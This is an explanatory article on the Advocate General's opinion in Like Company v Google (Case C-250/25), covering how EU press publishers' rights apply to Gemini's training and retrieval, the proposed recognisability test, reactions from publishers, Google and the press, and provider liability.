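# Reactions to the Advocate General's Opinion on Google Gemini and Press Publishers' Rights

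## The case and what the Advocate General proposed

In *Like Company v Google Ireland* (Case C-250/25), a Hungarian web publisher accuses Google of using its news articles in the answers of the chatbot Gemini without permission or payment. It is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, advised the judges on how to decide it. He concluded that a chatbot that fetches a news article and reuses it in an answer can infringe the publisher's rights in some circumstances, but that EU law generally permits companies to train AI models on protected works. The judges have not yet ruled and may disagree with him. Publishers, Google, law firms and scholars responded to his advice within the month.

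### The parties and the claim

Like Company runs several web portals in Hungary. One of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton, and the company relies on income from the advertising around them. That income depends on the number of visitors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), so the company earns nothing from a reader who gets the story from a chatbot without opening the page.

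The defendant, Google Ireland, is the Alphabet subsidiary that provides Gemini, originally called Bard, in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Like Company alleges that Google, through the chatbot, continuously copied its articles and made them available to the public between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. (The end date comes from the court's press release on the opinion; the 2025 summary gives 7 February 2024.) Like Company also alleges that Google trained Gemini on the articles. The only example it sets out in detail is Gemini's answer about an article on a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews* reports that Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, told the judges at the hearing that this only illustrated a wider practice.

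The company relies on the press publishers' right, which the EU created in Article 15 of Directive 2019/790, the directive on copyright in the digital single market. It confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles themselves, according to the full opinion as reported in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). Unlike copyright, which first belongs to the person who wrote the article, the press publishers' right belongs to the publisher. Szpunar understands its purpose as protecting the investment that goes into producing a press publication.

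The right has two parts, both of which the EU legislature took from an older copyright directive, Directive 2001/29. The reproduction right lets a publisher authorise or prohibit copying, in whole or in part, including temporary copying. The making available right lets it authorise or prohibit giving the public access to the material at a time and place of each person's choosing, as websites do.

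Both parts cover only the online use of press publications by "information society service providers", which in practice means online services such as search engines and chatbots. A press publication here is a collection, mainly of journalistic writing, that appears under a single title and informs the public under someone's editorial control, such as a newspaper or a regularly updated news site. Anyone may use individual words or "very short extracts" without permission. Like Company says Google took more than that. It also argues that courts should not measure a very short extract against the length of the article, because a fixed share of a long article could be a lot of text.

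Szpunar returned to the question of whether publishers still control what others do with articles they have put on the open web in an opinion of 19 November 2026 on a Belgian law about payments to publishers and artists. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that publishers' exclusive right does not apply where they themselves place their publications on an online service. But when a provider reuses something the publisher has already put online, that is a separate act and falls within the right. Like Company takes a similar line about its own articles. It says its agreement to let Google display them in search results does not cover Gemini's answers.

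Google disputes nearly all of this. It argues that the chatbot's answers neither reproduce the articles nor make them available to the public. It says the answers reach no "new public", a test from the court's earlier case law, because everyone on the internet could already read the originals. According to Google, the dolphin answer repeated a few facts from the article, and the chatbot made up most of the rest, which is known as "hallucination". If the judges still find copying, Google relies on the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining. The training took place outside Hungary, and Google argues that Hungarian law does not apply to it. Like Company replied at the hearing that technology companies could then escape European copyright rules simply by moving their servers.

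### Training and retrieval

Google can use a news article in two quite different ways, and almost every reaction to the opinion turns on the difference.

Gemini runs on large language models, which are neural networks that a developer trains by automated processing of large amounts of text. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, the developer copies texts into a dataset, puts them into a uniform format and processes them in rounds of training and testing. Software breaks each text into small units called tokens, and the model has to predict each token from those before it. After each wrong prediction, the software slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model. The trained model is a very large set of numbers that capture patterns in language. The Hungarian court wrote that Gemini stores no copies of the data and is not a database.

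However, a model can sometimes repeat a passage from its training text nearly word for word. Octavia Spineanu-Matei, one of the judges, asked Google at the hearing whether it acknowledged this risk. According to Courthouse News, Google's lawyer Albrecht Conrad conceded that no statistical system can rule it out completely, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced a specific article.

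Retrieval happens after training, each time a user asks a question. The service searches the web, fetches pages that look relevant and passes their text to the model together with the question. The model then writes an answer that draws on those pages, and the service sends it to the user. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or grounding. It lets a chatbot discuss yesterday's news, which is too recent to be in the model's training data.

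Training and retrieval therefore raise different legal problems. In training, an article is one of an enormous number, the copying happens long before anyone asks a question, and an outside publisher can hardly prove that its text was included. Retrieval involves a particular article at a particular moment, and the answer may replace a visit to the publisher's site. Retrieval may also produce two copies, one when the system fetches the page and another in the answer, which Szpunar examines separately.

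The distinction was less clear in the file from Budapest. The Hungarian court wrote that Gemini is not an information retrieval system, yet uses the Google Search database to collect data. At the hearing, Google's lawyers spoke mostly about how the model composes text word by word, and argued that it generates new language instead of retrieving stored articles. That is a fair description of the model alone, but it says little about a service that has just fetched the article and passed it to the model. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, published in May 2025 on the copyright blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, had described the link between the training questions and the facts of the case as spurious at best, since it was highly improbable that copies made in training had caused the alleged infringement. Szpunar came to much the same view eighteen months later.

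### The four questions and the hearing

When a court in a member state has to apply EU law and is unsure what it means, it can suspend the case and put questions to the Court of Justice. Lawyers call this a preliminary reference. The judges in Luxembourg interpret the law; they do not decide who wins. Here the referring court was the Budapest Környéki Törvényszék, a regional court for the Budapest area. Like Company had asked it to refer the case, on the ground that both sides needed to know how the law applied to a new technology before they could frame their arguments. The court agreed on 10 March 2025, and its request reached Luxembourg on 3 April. Its four questions were, in substance:

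1. When a chatbot displays text that partly matches a press publisher's web page, and the text is long enough to enjoy protection, does that amount to communicating the publication to the public? Does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
2. Does training a large language model amount to reproduction?
3. If it does, does the text and data mining exception cover it?
4. When a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of a press publication, and the chatbot then displays some or all of that publication, does the chatbot's provider reproduce it?

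The exception in the third question is Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, which permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible material for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out by reserving that use. The second and third questions therefore concern training, while the first and fourth concern what users see.

The court heard the case on 10 March 2026 in its Grand Chamber of fifteen judges, under its president, Koen Lenaerts. Spineanu-Matei is the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case. Hengeler Mueller (2026), the law firm that represents Google, reports that the European Commission and several member states also presented arguments. The Commission's lawyers urged the judges to distinguish training a model from its later output. They said detecting patterns across a large dataset is not in itself reproduction, though the assessment depends on how a given system works.

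Like Company's complaint seems to have covered more than the chatbot. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists Google Search and two of its AI features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, among the services the company complained about. The four questions mention only a chatbot, and Szpunar considered only that.

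Szpunar also asked questions of his own, and Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, singled out one line of questioning as particularly problematic. The title of his article, *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026), suggests he worried that Szpunar might merge what goes into a model and what comes out of it, which lawyers had been treating as separate issues. The final opinion has one part on training and another on the chatbot's answers.

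### What weight the opinion carries

An Advocate General is a member of the court who independently proposes a legal solution to a case but does not vote on the judgment. The judges begin deliberating once they have the proposal. Szpunar's opinion was due on 3 September 2026 but arrived two months late. Courthouse News had expected a judgment several months after the opinion, which would now put it in 2027.

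The judges are free to depart from the advice. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, says they often follow it, as does The Journal's *EU court adviser backs record €4.1 billion fine on Google*, which covers a different Google case. Neither gives a figure. A court can also reach the result its Advocate General recommends for different reasons, or leave out large parts of the reasoning. So the opinion is decent evidence of how the case will end, but weaker evidence of what the judgment will say on any single point, especially on points that Szpunar advises the judges not to decide.

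### The proposals

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) runs to roughly 240 numbered paragraphs, and Szpunar in effect apologises for its length. The Hungarian court had raised a wide range of issues, some of them hypothetical. Szpunar advises the judges to concentrate on the other issues, but also discusses the hypothetical ones to assist them.

Szpunar calls the part of the case about training hypothetical. The Court of Justice answers questions that a national court needs answered to decide a case, and he gives two reasons why the second and third questions fail that test. First, nothing in the file supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Second, training a model is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the press publishers' right would not cover it even if Google had used the articles. He therefore proposes that the Court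 declare both questions inadmissible.

He still answers them. In his analysis, training involves copying protected works, but the text and data mining exception generally permits it. He cautions in point 3, however, that on the hypothetical matters he will sometimes express only a provisional view, "reserving the right to refine the latter in future cases". This weakens his position on training, the best-known statement in the opinion, because it answers no question that Szpunar thinks the court should take up. If the judges accept his advice on admissibility, they need not address training.

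The first and fourth questions are the relevant ones. Szpunar finds them admissible because Gemini has presumably used Like Company's articles to answer users, and because retrieval, unlike training, is an online use of a press publication. On the substance, he starts from the premise that the publishers' right protects an article's form of expression, the particular way it tells its story. The facts it reports remain free for everyone to use, since the legislature did not mean to give publishers a monopoly on the news.

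According to the press release on the opinion, whether a chatbot's use of an article then falls under the reproduction right depends on how the chatbot accessed the article and what its answer reuses (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), in its Spanish version). It counts against the provider if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around effective technical measures such as a paywall. The answer may relate the facts, but it may not recognisably reuse the article's form of expression to the point that the reader no longer needs the original.

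These two tests correspond to the two copies that retrieval can involve, the fetched page and the finished answer. Rijo reads the tests as alternatives, so failing either would be enough. Like Company's site has no paywall, which suggests that its claim will depend on the second test.

Szpunar sets a higher threshold for infringing the making available right. A provider generally infringes it when the article's form of expression is *systematically* recognisable, to that same degree, in the chatbot's answers to users who ask about the article. A single answer that copies too closely could therefore infringe the reproduction right without infringing the making available right.

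Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for what its chatbot writes if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open on the web have implicitly agreed to their reuse.

The case will return to Hungary whatever the Court of Justice decides. The regional court there will have to establish which articles Gemini retrieved and how, compare the answers with the originals, and look at what Google did to prevent copying. Szpunar offers brief guidance, including a remark that the dolphin answer does not appear to meet the test for infringement, but assessing the evidence is up to the Hungarian court. The Court of Justice's interpretation of the law will bind that court and every other national court in the EU that faces a similar problem.

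## What the European Publishers Council and Google said

Google and the European Publishers Council, which lobbies for large European media companies, both responded within a day of the opinion. The Council discussed chatbots that answer readers with publishers' reporting, while Google mostly discussed training, the part of the case that Szpunar considers hypothetical.

### The European Publishers Council

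The European Publishers Council (2026) headed its release of 3 November "AI Cannot Build its News Services at Journalism's Expense" and welcomed "the Recognition of Publishers' Rights". It praised "important elements" of the opinion but questioned whether part of Szpunar's interpretation would affect publishers' ability to control and license the use of their journalism by AI services. It also described the case as fundamental to the future of "primary source journalism". In March, Like Company's lawyer had made a similar claim, telling the judges, according to Courthouse News, "We are deciding the future of quality journalism."

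Publishers have had their own right since 2019, but they did not know whether it covers a chatbot that fetches an article and rewrites it. Advocate General Szpunar says it can, and he rejects Google's argument that leaving an article open on the web amounts to consent. Those two findings are presumably among the elements the Council liked.

The Council's reservation is harder to identify, because the opening sentence does not specify which interpretation it means. Several parts of the opinion would fit. Szpunar treats the facts in an article as free to use, so a chatbot that retells the news in its own way needs no licence. He also treats some of the copies made during retrieval as harmless. One of his headings describes them as "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances, so a publisher with no paywall or bot block could have little say over whether a chatbot fetches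 its pages. He would also let developers train models on protected works unless the rightholder has opted out.

The first two are the more likely targets, given what the Council told journalists about AI answers, but training can't be ruled out. When the UK's competition authority consulted on new rules for Google, the Council replied that such rules would work only if publishers' choice was "genuinely operational" and enforceable. It wanted separate choices for grounding, training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). The Council therefore uses "control" to mean much more than control over the wording of a chatbot's answers.

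In a Reuters report reprinted in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Kitson, 2026), the European Publishers Council distinguished between allowing search indexing and authorising AI answers that substitute for original reporting. A search engine indexes a page to list it in its results with a link, which can bring the publisher a reader. An AI answer may leave the reader with no reason to click.

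Like the Council, Szpunar does not treat an open page as permission. But the Council's phrase "authorising AI answers" suggests that all such answers need a publisher's permission, whereas on his interpretation only those that fail his test on access or on form of expression need it.

The two sides also mean different things by substitution. Suppose a newspaper spends three months establishing that a minister took a bribe, and a chatbot fetches the story and reports the bribe in one sentence. Many readers will then not visit the newspaper's site, which is the harm that worries the Council. But the sentence states a fact without copying how the newspaper expressed it, so under Szpunar's test the chatbot appears to be free to report it. In point 2 of the opinion, he records publishers' argument that AI summaries may replace their articles and so threaten their revenue and "ultimately, their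 viability". He protects them against that harm only where the chatbot has also copied the form of expression or gained access unlawfully.

According to Kitson, Angela Mills Wade, the Council's executive director, said, "Publishers should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights." She added that Google should not be able to use its control over access to audiences as leverage to obtain content for its AI services.

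The European Publishers Council had made almost the same argument before the opinion. On 23 October, it objected to Meta's proposed commercial terms, saying publishers should not have to choose between reaching readers through "gatekeeping platforms" and accepting unrelated uses of their journalism. It had also filed an antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, and AI Mode, which gives conversational answers. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on that complaint, the Council called copyright "central to the facts" but said "the core problem is competition".

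The opinion offers little help with a competition problem. Szpunar was interpreting a publisher's exclusive right, and none of his headings concerns Google's power in search. In point 4 he warns that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of the consequences of AI. The remark is about AI in general, but it also applies to Mills Wade's complaint, because a publisher could have a good claim against Gemini and still be afraid of losing its place in Google's results.

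### Google

In the report that Kitson reprints, Google's spokesperson called Europe's text and data mining exceptions "vital for Europe's competitiveness and AI development" and acknowledged the opinion as "recognising that EU law permits AI training on publicly available information". The spokesperson also said that Gemini "learns linguistic patterns to create original outputs rather than replicating content" and that controls let publishers opt out.

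The competitiveness argument supports keeping the exceptions and seems aimed more at lawmakers than at the judges. Szpunar had the narrower task of interpreting the existing exception. His headings show that he worked from its wording, context and purpose, then checked the result against the "three-step test". Under that test, an exception must be confined to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the rightholder's interests. He concluded that the exception passes.

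Google correctly reports the direction of Szpunar's advice on training, although the directive's term is "lawfully accessible", not "publicly available", and the permission applies only if the rightholder has not opted out. Google also omits that he advises the court not to rule on training.

Only the third point concerns Gemini's answers, and it attributes them to what the model learned in training. Retrieval does not come up, although chatbots like Gemini usually fetch press articles to answer questions about current events, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). A model that has just received an article's text can follow it closely or loosely, regardless of the patterns it learned in training.

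"Original" can mean two things here. Google appears to mean that Gemini composes new sentences instead of pasting in old ones. That may well be true of most answers, but as Rijo reports, Szpunar does not think that paraphrase by itself puts an answer beyond the law. A chatbot could produce sentences that nobody has written before and still recognisably reuse an article's form of expression. (The answer about the dolphins was original in a less flattering sense. Gemini gave the dimensions of a pool that the article had never mentioned.)

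Google's reference to opting out is also open to question, because the available controls do different things. *The Media Pluralism Paradox*, an article published on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog before the opinion, notes that the Google-Extended control lets a site refuse certain model training but does not keep its articles out of AI Overviews. To avoid those summaries, publishers have to limit how their pages appear in search, which makes them less visible. AI Overviews is separate from the Gemini chatbot, so this does not show that Google's claim about Gemini is false. But it does explain how Mills Wade and Google can disagree about whether the same controls give publishers a real choice.

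Google's spokesperson also did not mention some of the points in the opinion most favorable to the company, including that facts remain free to use and that Szpunar doubts the dolphin answer infringes anything. Perhaps Google saw little to gain from drawing attention to an answer that was largely made up. Training also matters more to Google than one Hungarian lawsuit, because every new model depends on it.

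The table sets the remarks in the Reuters report against the opinion.

| | Took up | Did not mention | What Szpunar advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Publishers Council | The difference between search indexing and AI answers; answers that substitute for reporting; Google's leverage from search | Training; the freedom to reuse facts; the dolphin answer | Leaving articles open is not consent to their reuse. A chatbot infringes only if it gains access unlawfully or recognisably reuses the form of expression so far that the reader no longer needs the original. |
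| Google | The value of the mining exceptions; permission to train; original outputs; opt-outs | Retrieval; the rejection of implied consent; the dolphin answer | Training is generally permitted unless the rightholder opts out, but the court should not rule on it here. Reusing retrieved articles can infringe the press publishers' right. |

### How the press reported the opinion

The Jerusalem Post carried an early version of Reuters' story at 11:28 on 3 November, under the title *Google's Gemini AI may violate copyright laws, EU court adviser says*. The first sentence says that Gemini's use of press publications "may in certain circumstances infringe copyright rules". The story then covers the freedom to reuse facts and the exception for training. It does not yet call the opinion a setback for Google, and it quotes neither side.

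Reuters' evening report, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), by Inti Landauro and Foo Yun Chee, opens with "Google faced a setback on Tuesday". The words "in certain circumstances", which had earlier been in the first sentence, now appear in a quotation further down. The report adds that a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees and could help online media that have lost traffic to AI summaries. It also mentions that the dispute has prompted complaints to EU and national antitrust regulators. This background is useful, but Szpunar's advice had not changed since the morning.

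The French news agency AFP was more cautious. It reported in *Google Gemini May Break Press Copyright Rules* (2026) that Gemini "could be in breach of copyright rules" in certain instances. The article's first three paragraphs cover both halves of the opinion, the possible breach and the permission for training, without declaring a winner.

The following day, McDermott (2026) covered the opinion in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* for IPWatchdog, a website about intellectual property. Her headline doesn't name a winner either. Like Szpunar, it emphasizes what a chatbot may do with the news, and it doesn't mention training.

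All these headlines refer to copyright, which is understandable shorthand but slightly inaccurate, because Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right, which Szpunar calls "copyright-related". A freelance journalist who read only the headlines might conclude that Szpunar had found a possible infringement of writers' rights, which were not at issue. Reuters and AFP both quote his statement that training is "freely permitted" under the mining exception. The Reuters text that Kitson reprints does not mention that the permission lapses when a rightholder opts out, or that Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the training questions.

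Whether the opinion is a "setback" for Google depends on what it is compared with, and Google had asked for a great deal. If the judges follow Szpunar, Google will lose its argument about consent outright and will no longer be able to treat chatbot answers as entirely outside the press publishers' right. It could also be responsible for what Gemini writes. That would be a setback for a company that wants to answer questions about the news without asking publishers first.

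The word is misleading as a description of the lawsuit. Like Company could win the legal argument in Luxembourg and still lose its case in Hungary unless it can show the Hungarian court better examples than the dolphin answer. Rijo gave a fairer description on the day of the opinion, writing that its conclusions "cut both ways".

A judgment along Szpunar's lines would not by itself lead to the fees that Reuters mentions, because it would not make Google pay for every news article that Gemini uses. Google could buy licences, or it could adjust Gemini so that its answers give the facts without copying the way an article expresses them. Under Szpunar's reading of the right, Google would owe publishers nothing if it did the latter and respected paywalls and similar barriers.

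## When a chatbot's answer copies an article, and who is responsible

Szpunar proposes a two-part test for when Google would have to pay for using a news article in a Gemini answer. As the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises it, the answer must recognisably reuse the article's form of expression, and reuse so much of it that the reader no longer needs the article.

An answer has to meet both conditions. A summary that gives only facts fails the first, even if it means one fewer visit to the publisher's site. If a chatbot borrows one memorable phrase but leaves out most of the story, people who know the article will recognise the phrase, but the answer fails the second condition because other readers would still need the article to learn what happened.

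### Facts, expression and paraphrase

The freedom to repeat facts comes from the directive's preamble, which explains what the legislature intended. Recital 57 excludes "mere facts" from the publishers' right. An article's expression is harder to define. The Court of Justice addressed the question for copyright in 2009 in *Infopaq*, a case about a Danish company that sent its customers eleven-word snippets from newspapers. The judges held that nobody owns individual words, but that an author can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them. On that view, expression includes a journalist's sentences, the order in which she presents information and the details she puts side by side.

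This helps explain why Szpunar, as Rijo reports, does not treat paraphrase as a complete defence. A writer who replaces every word with a synonym still keeps the original order and combination. A rule that barred only identical wording would be nearly useless against a language model, which can reword a whole article in seconds. But if every similarity in structure counted, publishers would come close to owning the news, because there are few ways to report a simple fact, such as a council closing a road.

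Recognisability can distinguish the two, and the court has used it before. In *Pelham* (2019), which concerned a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording, the judges held that a musician who alters a sample until it is unrecognisable to the ear does not reproduce the recording. Szpunar was the Advocate General in that case too and had proposed a stricter rule. He later adopted recognisability in *Mio/konektra*, a pair of copyright disputes about furniture. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, reports that the court largely agreed with him. So the judges have already accepted this part of his test, at least for copyright.

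Fernández Carballo (2026), in *Beyond AI News Summaries*, calls the opinion a significant development in how EU copyright law applies to generative AI. Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers is about the press publishers' right. But authors and photographers who sue AI companies for copyright infringement could use much of his reasoning, because they will also have to show what a chatbot copied from their work.

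They would not want to borrow the other element, because a copyright owner does not normally have to show that a copy replaces the original. Szpunar's test therefore seems to give a publisher less protection against small borrowings than the journalist who wrote the article may have. He treats them differently because he understands the publishers' right as protecting an investment, and a borrowed phrase harms that investment much less than a substitute for the whole article does. The drawback is that whether an answer replaces an article depends on what the reader needs. One line is enough for someone who wants the date of the last ferry, but someone who grew up in the village may want the whole article. A national judge will have to decide which reader to consider.

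### The dolphin answer

The article about the dolphins appeared on balatonkornyeke.hu on 21 July 2023. Its subject was the Hungarian singer Kozsó and his plan to keep freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. An unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian.

According to Rijo, Gemini's answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. (A full pool of that size would hold 1,875.) The answer also included claims that some critics feared the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment. Szpunar notes that the article gave no basis for the pool, its size or the public's reaction.

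This is quite different from the publisher's accusation, reported in heise online's *AI training with protected works becomes a case for the ECJ*, that Gemini had reproduced the article in a "more or less verbatim summary". The article doesn't mention a pool, so Gemini cannot have copied that detail from it. Without the invented details, the answer as Rijo describes it consists mostly of the statement that Kozsó wants to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, which the user had already included in the question.

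It is easy to see why Szpunar thinks the answer does not appear to meet his test, since the part that matches the article is factual and the rest came from somewhere else. A confident fabrication can keep people away from an article as effectively as an accurate summary, because a reader who believes it will not know to check. This weakens the other possible argument, that the reader needed the original more than ever to find out which parts were true. That weakness makes no difference here, since the answer seems to have copied so little of the article's expression.

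Before the opinion, Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* summarised Google's defence: any resemblance to Like Company's articles was incidental or the result of hallucination. That is a good defence of the dolphin answer, but it would be a poor one for an answer that closely followed four paragraphs of an article and made up a fifth, because the reproduction right covers copying in part as well as in whole. Readers could also blame the publisher for the invented paragraph, which might leave it worse off than if Gemini had copied everything.

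There is also some doubt about whether Gemini used the article. *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, made its view of chatbots conditional on proof that the answer derives from the protected text. It noted that commentators expected this to be hard to prove for language models, because outsiders may not know what the models were trained on. Proof should be easier when a chatbot retrieves pages, since the service could keep a record of each one it uses. But a chatbot that had just retrieved the article would presumably have mentioned the aquarium, and the answer looks more like something a model could have composed from the question alone. Szpunar only presumes that Gemini used Like Company's articles, so the Hungarian court will have to determine whether it did.

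Like Company could offer that court other examples, but they would need to be fairly old. The press publishers' right lasts two years from the January after publication, so it expired for the dolphin article at the end of 2025. The company can still sue over what Gemini did while the right was in force.

### One story, three answers

The dolphin answer differs too much from the article to show where copying begins. In the following example, the village, the ferry and the answers are invented. Suppose a local paper publishes this item.

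> Ilona Varga has unlocked the ferry office in Nádfalva before dawn for thirty-one years, and nobody from the council has ever thanked her. On Monday the council closed the office. The last boat leaves on 30 September. After that, the village's 212 residents will have to drive 40 kilometres around the lake to buy bread, past the landing stage where most of them learned to swim.

A chatbot fetches the item lawfully and gives a user the bare facts:

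> Nádfalva's council decided on Monday to close the village ferry office. The last ferry runs on 30 September. The 212 residents will then have to drive 40 kilometres to the shops.

This answer is allowed under Szpunar's test because it uses only information from the article, although it may well satisfy the user and the newspaper may lose a visit.

Now suppose the chatbot gives a near-verbatim answer:

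> Ilona Varga has unlocked the ferry office in Nádfalva before dawn for thirty-one years, and nobody from the council has thanked her. On Monday it thanked her by closing the office. The last boat leaves on 30 September, after which residents will have to drive 40 kilometres around the lake to buy bread.

This answer almost certainly reproduces the article. The chatbot has moved one phrase and trimmed a few others. Anyone who had read the article would recognise it in the answer, and hardly anyone who read the answer would need to open the article.

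A close retelling is more difficult:

> Ilona Varga has opened Nádfalva's ferry office before sunrise for 31 years without a word of thanks from the council. On Monday, the council shut the office down. After the last ferry sails on 30 September, the 212 villagers will have to travel 40 kilometres around the lake for a loaf of bread, past the jetty where most of them first swam.

The retelling never shares more than four words in a row with the item, so software that looks for copied passages might well miss it. But the retelling keeps the joke about the thanks, the move from one woman's mornings to the whole village's bread, and the swimming at the end, so a court that followed Szpunar would probably find that it reproduces the item.

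Google's lawyers could reply that Varga's 31 years working there and people learning to swim at the landing stage are facts, and that each is free to use on its own. The paper's claim rests on how it chose and arranged these details. A chatbot answer that dropped the joke and the swimming but kept the rest would be a borderline case on which reasonable judges could disagree.

The result also depends on how the journalist writes. If the paper had printed only that the council voted on Monday to close the ferry office and that the last boat leaves on 30 September, a chatbot could hardly report the vote without resembling that item, and there would be very little expression to recognise. The test therefore protects publishers of features more than publishers of plain reports. This fits poorly with the aim of protecting investment, because the paper may have spent more on sending someone to the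 council meeting than on writing the joke.

### "Very short extracts"

Article 15 excludes "very short extracts" from the publishers' right but sets no word limit. Recital 58 says such uses may not undermine publishers' investment, but adds that courts should not read the exclusion so broadly that the right loses its effect. A chatbot that quoted only the nine-word sentence about the council's thanks, the best line in the ferry item, would probably be within the exclusion.

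Before the opinion, the copyright scholars Bonadio and Guadamuz relied on this exclusion in a Google-funded paper, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026). They argue that paraphrased summaries fall outside Article 15 when they stay within "very short extracts" and, like Google, that such summaries reach no new public.

Szpunar, Bonadio and Guadamuz would agree on the result for many everyday answers. If a chatbot summarizes an article in a sentence or two of its own, the publisher has no claim under either view. Szpunar's reason is that the answer conveys only facts, while Bonadio and Guadamuz can also rely on how little the answer takes from the article.

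Their argument is less convincing for a longer paraphrase. In ordinary language, an extract is a passage taken from a text. The close retelling of the ferry item contains hardly any such passages, so one could say that its extracts are very short, but it reuses the whole item. If a court looked only at the length of matching passages, a chatbot could retell every article on a news site in full and remain within the exclusion, provided it kept changing the words. That reading seems to conflict with Recital 58, and it is hard to reconcile with Szpunar's view that paraphrase does not by itself exempt an answer from the law.

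Szpunar deals with the exclusion early, when he explains why the court should answer the questions about the chatbot's answers. He writes in one heading that Google's use is "not manifestly free" under Article 15. This cautious finding is enough to justify answering the questions, but a national court could still decide that a particular answer took too little to matter.

The court's earlier case law poses a difficulty for the argument about a new public. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a school put on its website a photograph that a pupil had found freely available on a travel site. The judges held that the school had addressed a new public, because the photographer had been thinking only of visitors to the travel site. A link would have been different, since it sends people to the original page, where the owner can still take the material down. A chatbot's answer that contains an article's expression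 is more like the school's copy than like a link. If the answer contains none of the article's expression, the comparison is weaker, but the publisher's claim then fails anyway.

### One answer or many

The making available right raises the question of whether a chatbot's answer to one person can amount to giving the public access to an article. A website offers every visitor the same page, but the next person who asks a chatbot may get a different answer. The reproduction right does not raise this problem.

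Scholars and bloggers had mostly leaned towards yes. The IPKat thought that a chatbot likely engages both rights once a claimant has shown that the answer derives from protected content. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a doctrinal article on the case, argued that spreading AI-generated text through public interfaces may amount to communicating a work to the public. (Making available on demand is one form of such communication.)

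Szpunar agrees that a chatbot can infringe the making available right, but he separates it from the reproduction right more sharply than the IPKat did. He requires the form of expression to be *systematically* recognisable, which makes sense for a right concerned with public access. If one user in a thousand gets the ferry item nearly word for word, the chatbot has made a copy, but the other 999 could not have read the item there. If almost everyone who asks gets it, the chatbot is in effect a second place where the public can read the paper.

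A publisher would then have to prove a pattern. It could put the same question to the chatbot many times, vary the wording, and compare the answers with the article. Google could dispute the choice of questions, because an instruction to repeat an article sentence by sentence is likely to produce more copying than a question about news from the lake, and a publisher has an obvious reason to prefer the instruction. The court would also have to decide how frequent the copying must be to count as a pattern. If sixty out of a hundred answers closely copied the article, a publisher might call the copying systematic, while Google might attribute it to an unreliable filter.

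Like Company is far from proving this. It described only one answer in detail, and even if that answer had copied the dolphin article word for word, it could not have shown what other users received.

### Who is responsible

Suppose an answer copies an article. Google didn't write the answer the way a newspaper's staff write an editorial, and the user may have asked for exactly that text. If the user counted as the one copying, the publisher would often have no one to sue, because Article 15 does not apply to private or non-commercial uses by individual users.

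Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it lacks credible and effective measures against them. A company whose product depends on giving people publishers' articles would therefore be responsible even if it had good filters.

The wording about measures closely resembles what the Court of Justice said in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which concerned music and medical reference books that users had uploaded to online platforms without permission. The Court said a platform could be responsible if it failed to take the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. Publishers have grounds to object to the comparison, because YouTube's videos are uploaded by its users, whereas Google's own system fetches the article and writes the answer. A newspaper that printed a rival's story would be responsible even if its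 editors usually prevented such copying.

Even so, Szpunar's approach has some merit. Nobody at Google reads each answer before it goes out, and some users deliberately push a chatbot into repeating a text. It would be harsh to hold the company liable whenever one of them succeeds. That reasoning is less persuasive when someone asks an ordinary question about the news and the chatbot copies an article without being asked to.

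The scope of the first situation is open to much argument. A service that advertised full retellings of newspaper articles would clearly fall within it. Gemini is a general chatbot that also writes computer code and plans holidays, so Google can argue that copying the press is not part of its business. Publishers will answer that Google's business is to keep readers on the chatbot's page. Under Szpunar's test, however, the relevant "uses" are those that recognisably reuse an article's expression. A company that makes money by summarising facts does not depend on such uses, even if publishers lose a lot of traffic.

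The second situation matters more to other companies in practice. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* concludes from the opinion that AI developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. This advice is sound, but it could mislead in two ways. First, Szpunar places responsibility on the chatbot's provider, which may not be the company that developed the model. A bank or phone maker that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model could also be a provider. Second, a company that blocked only word-for-word copying would still let through answers like the close retelling of the ferry item.

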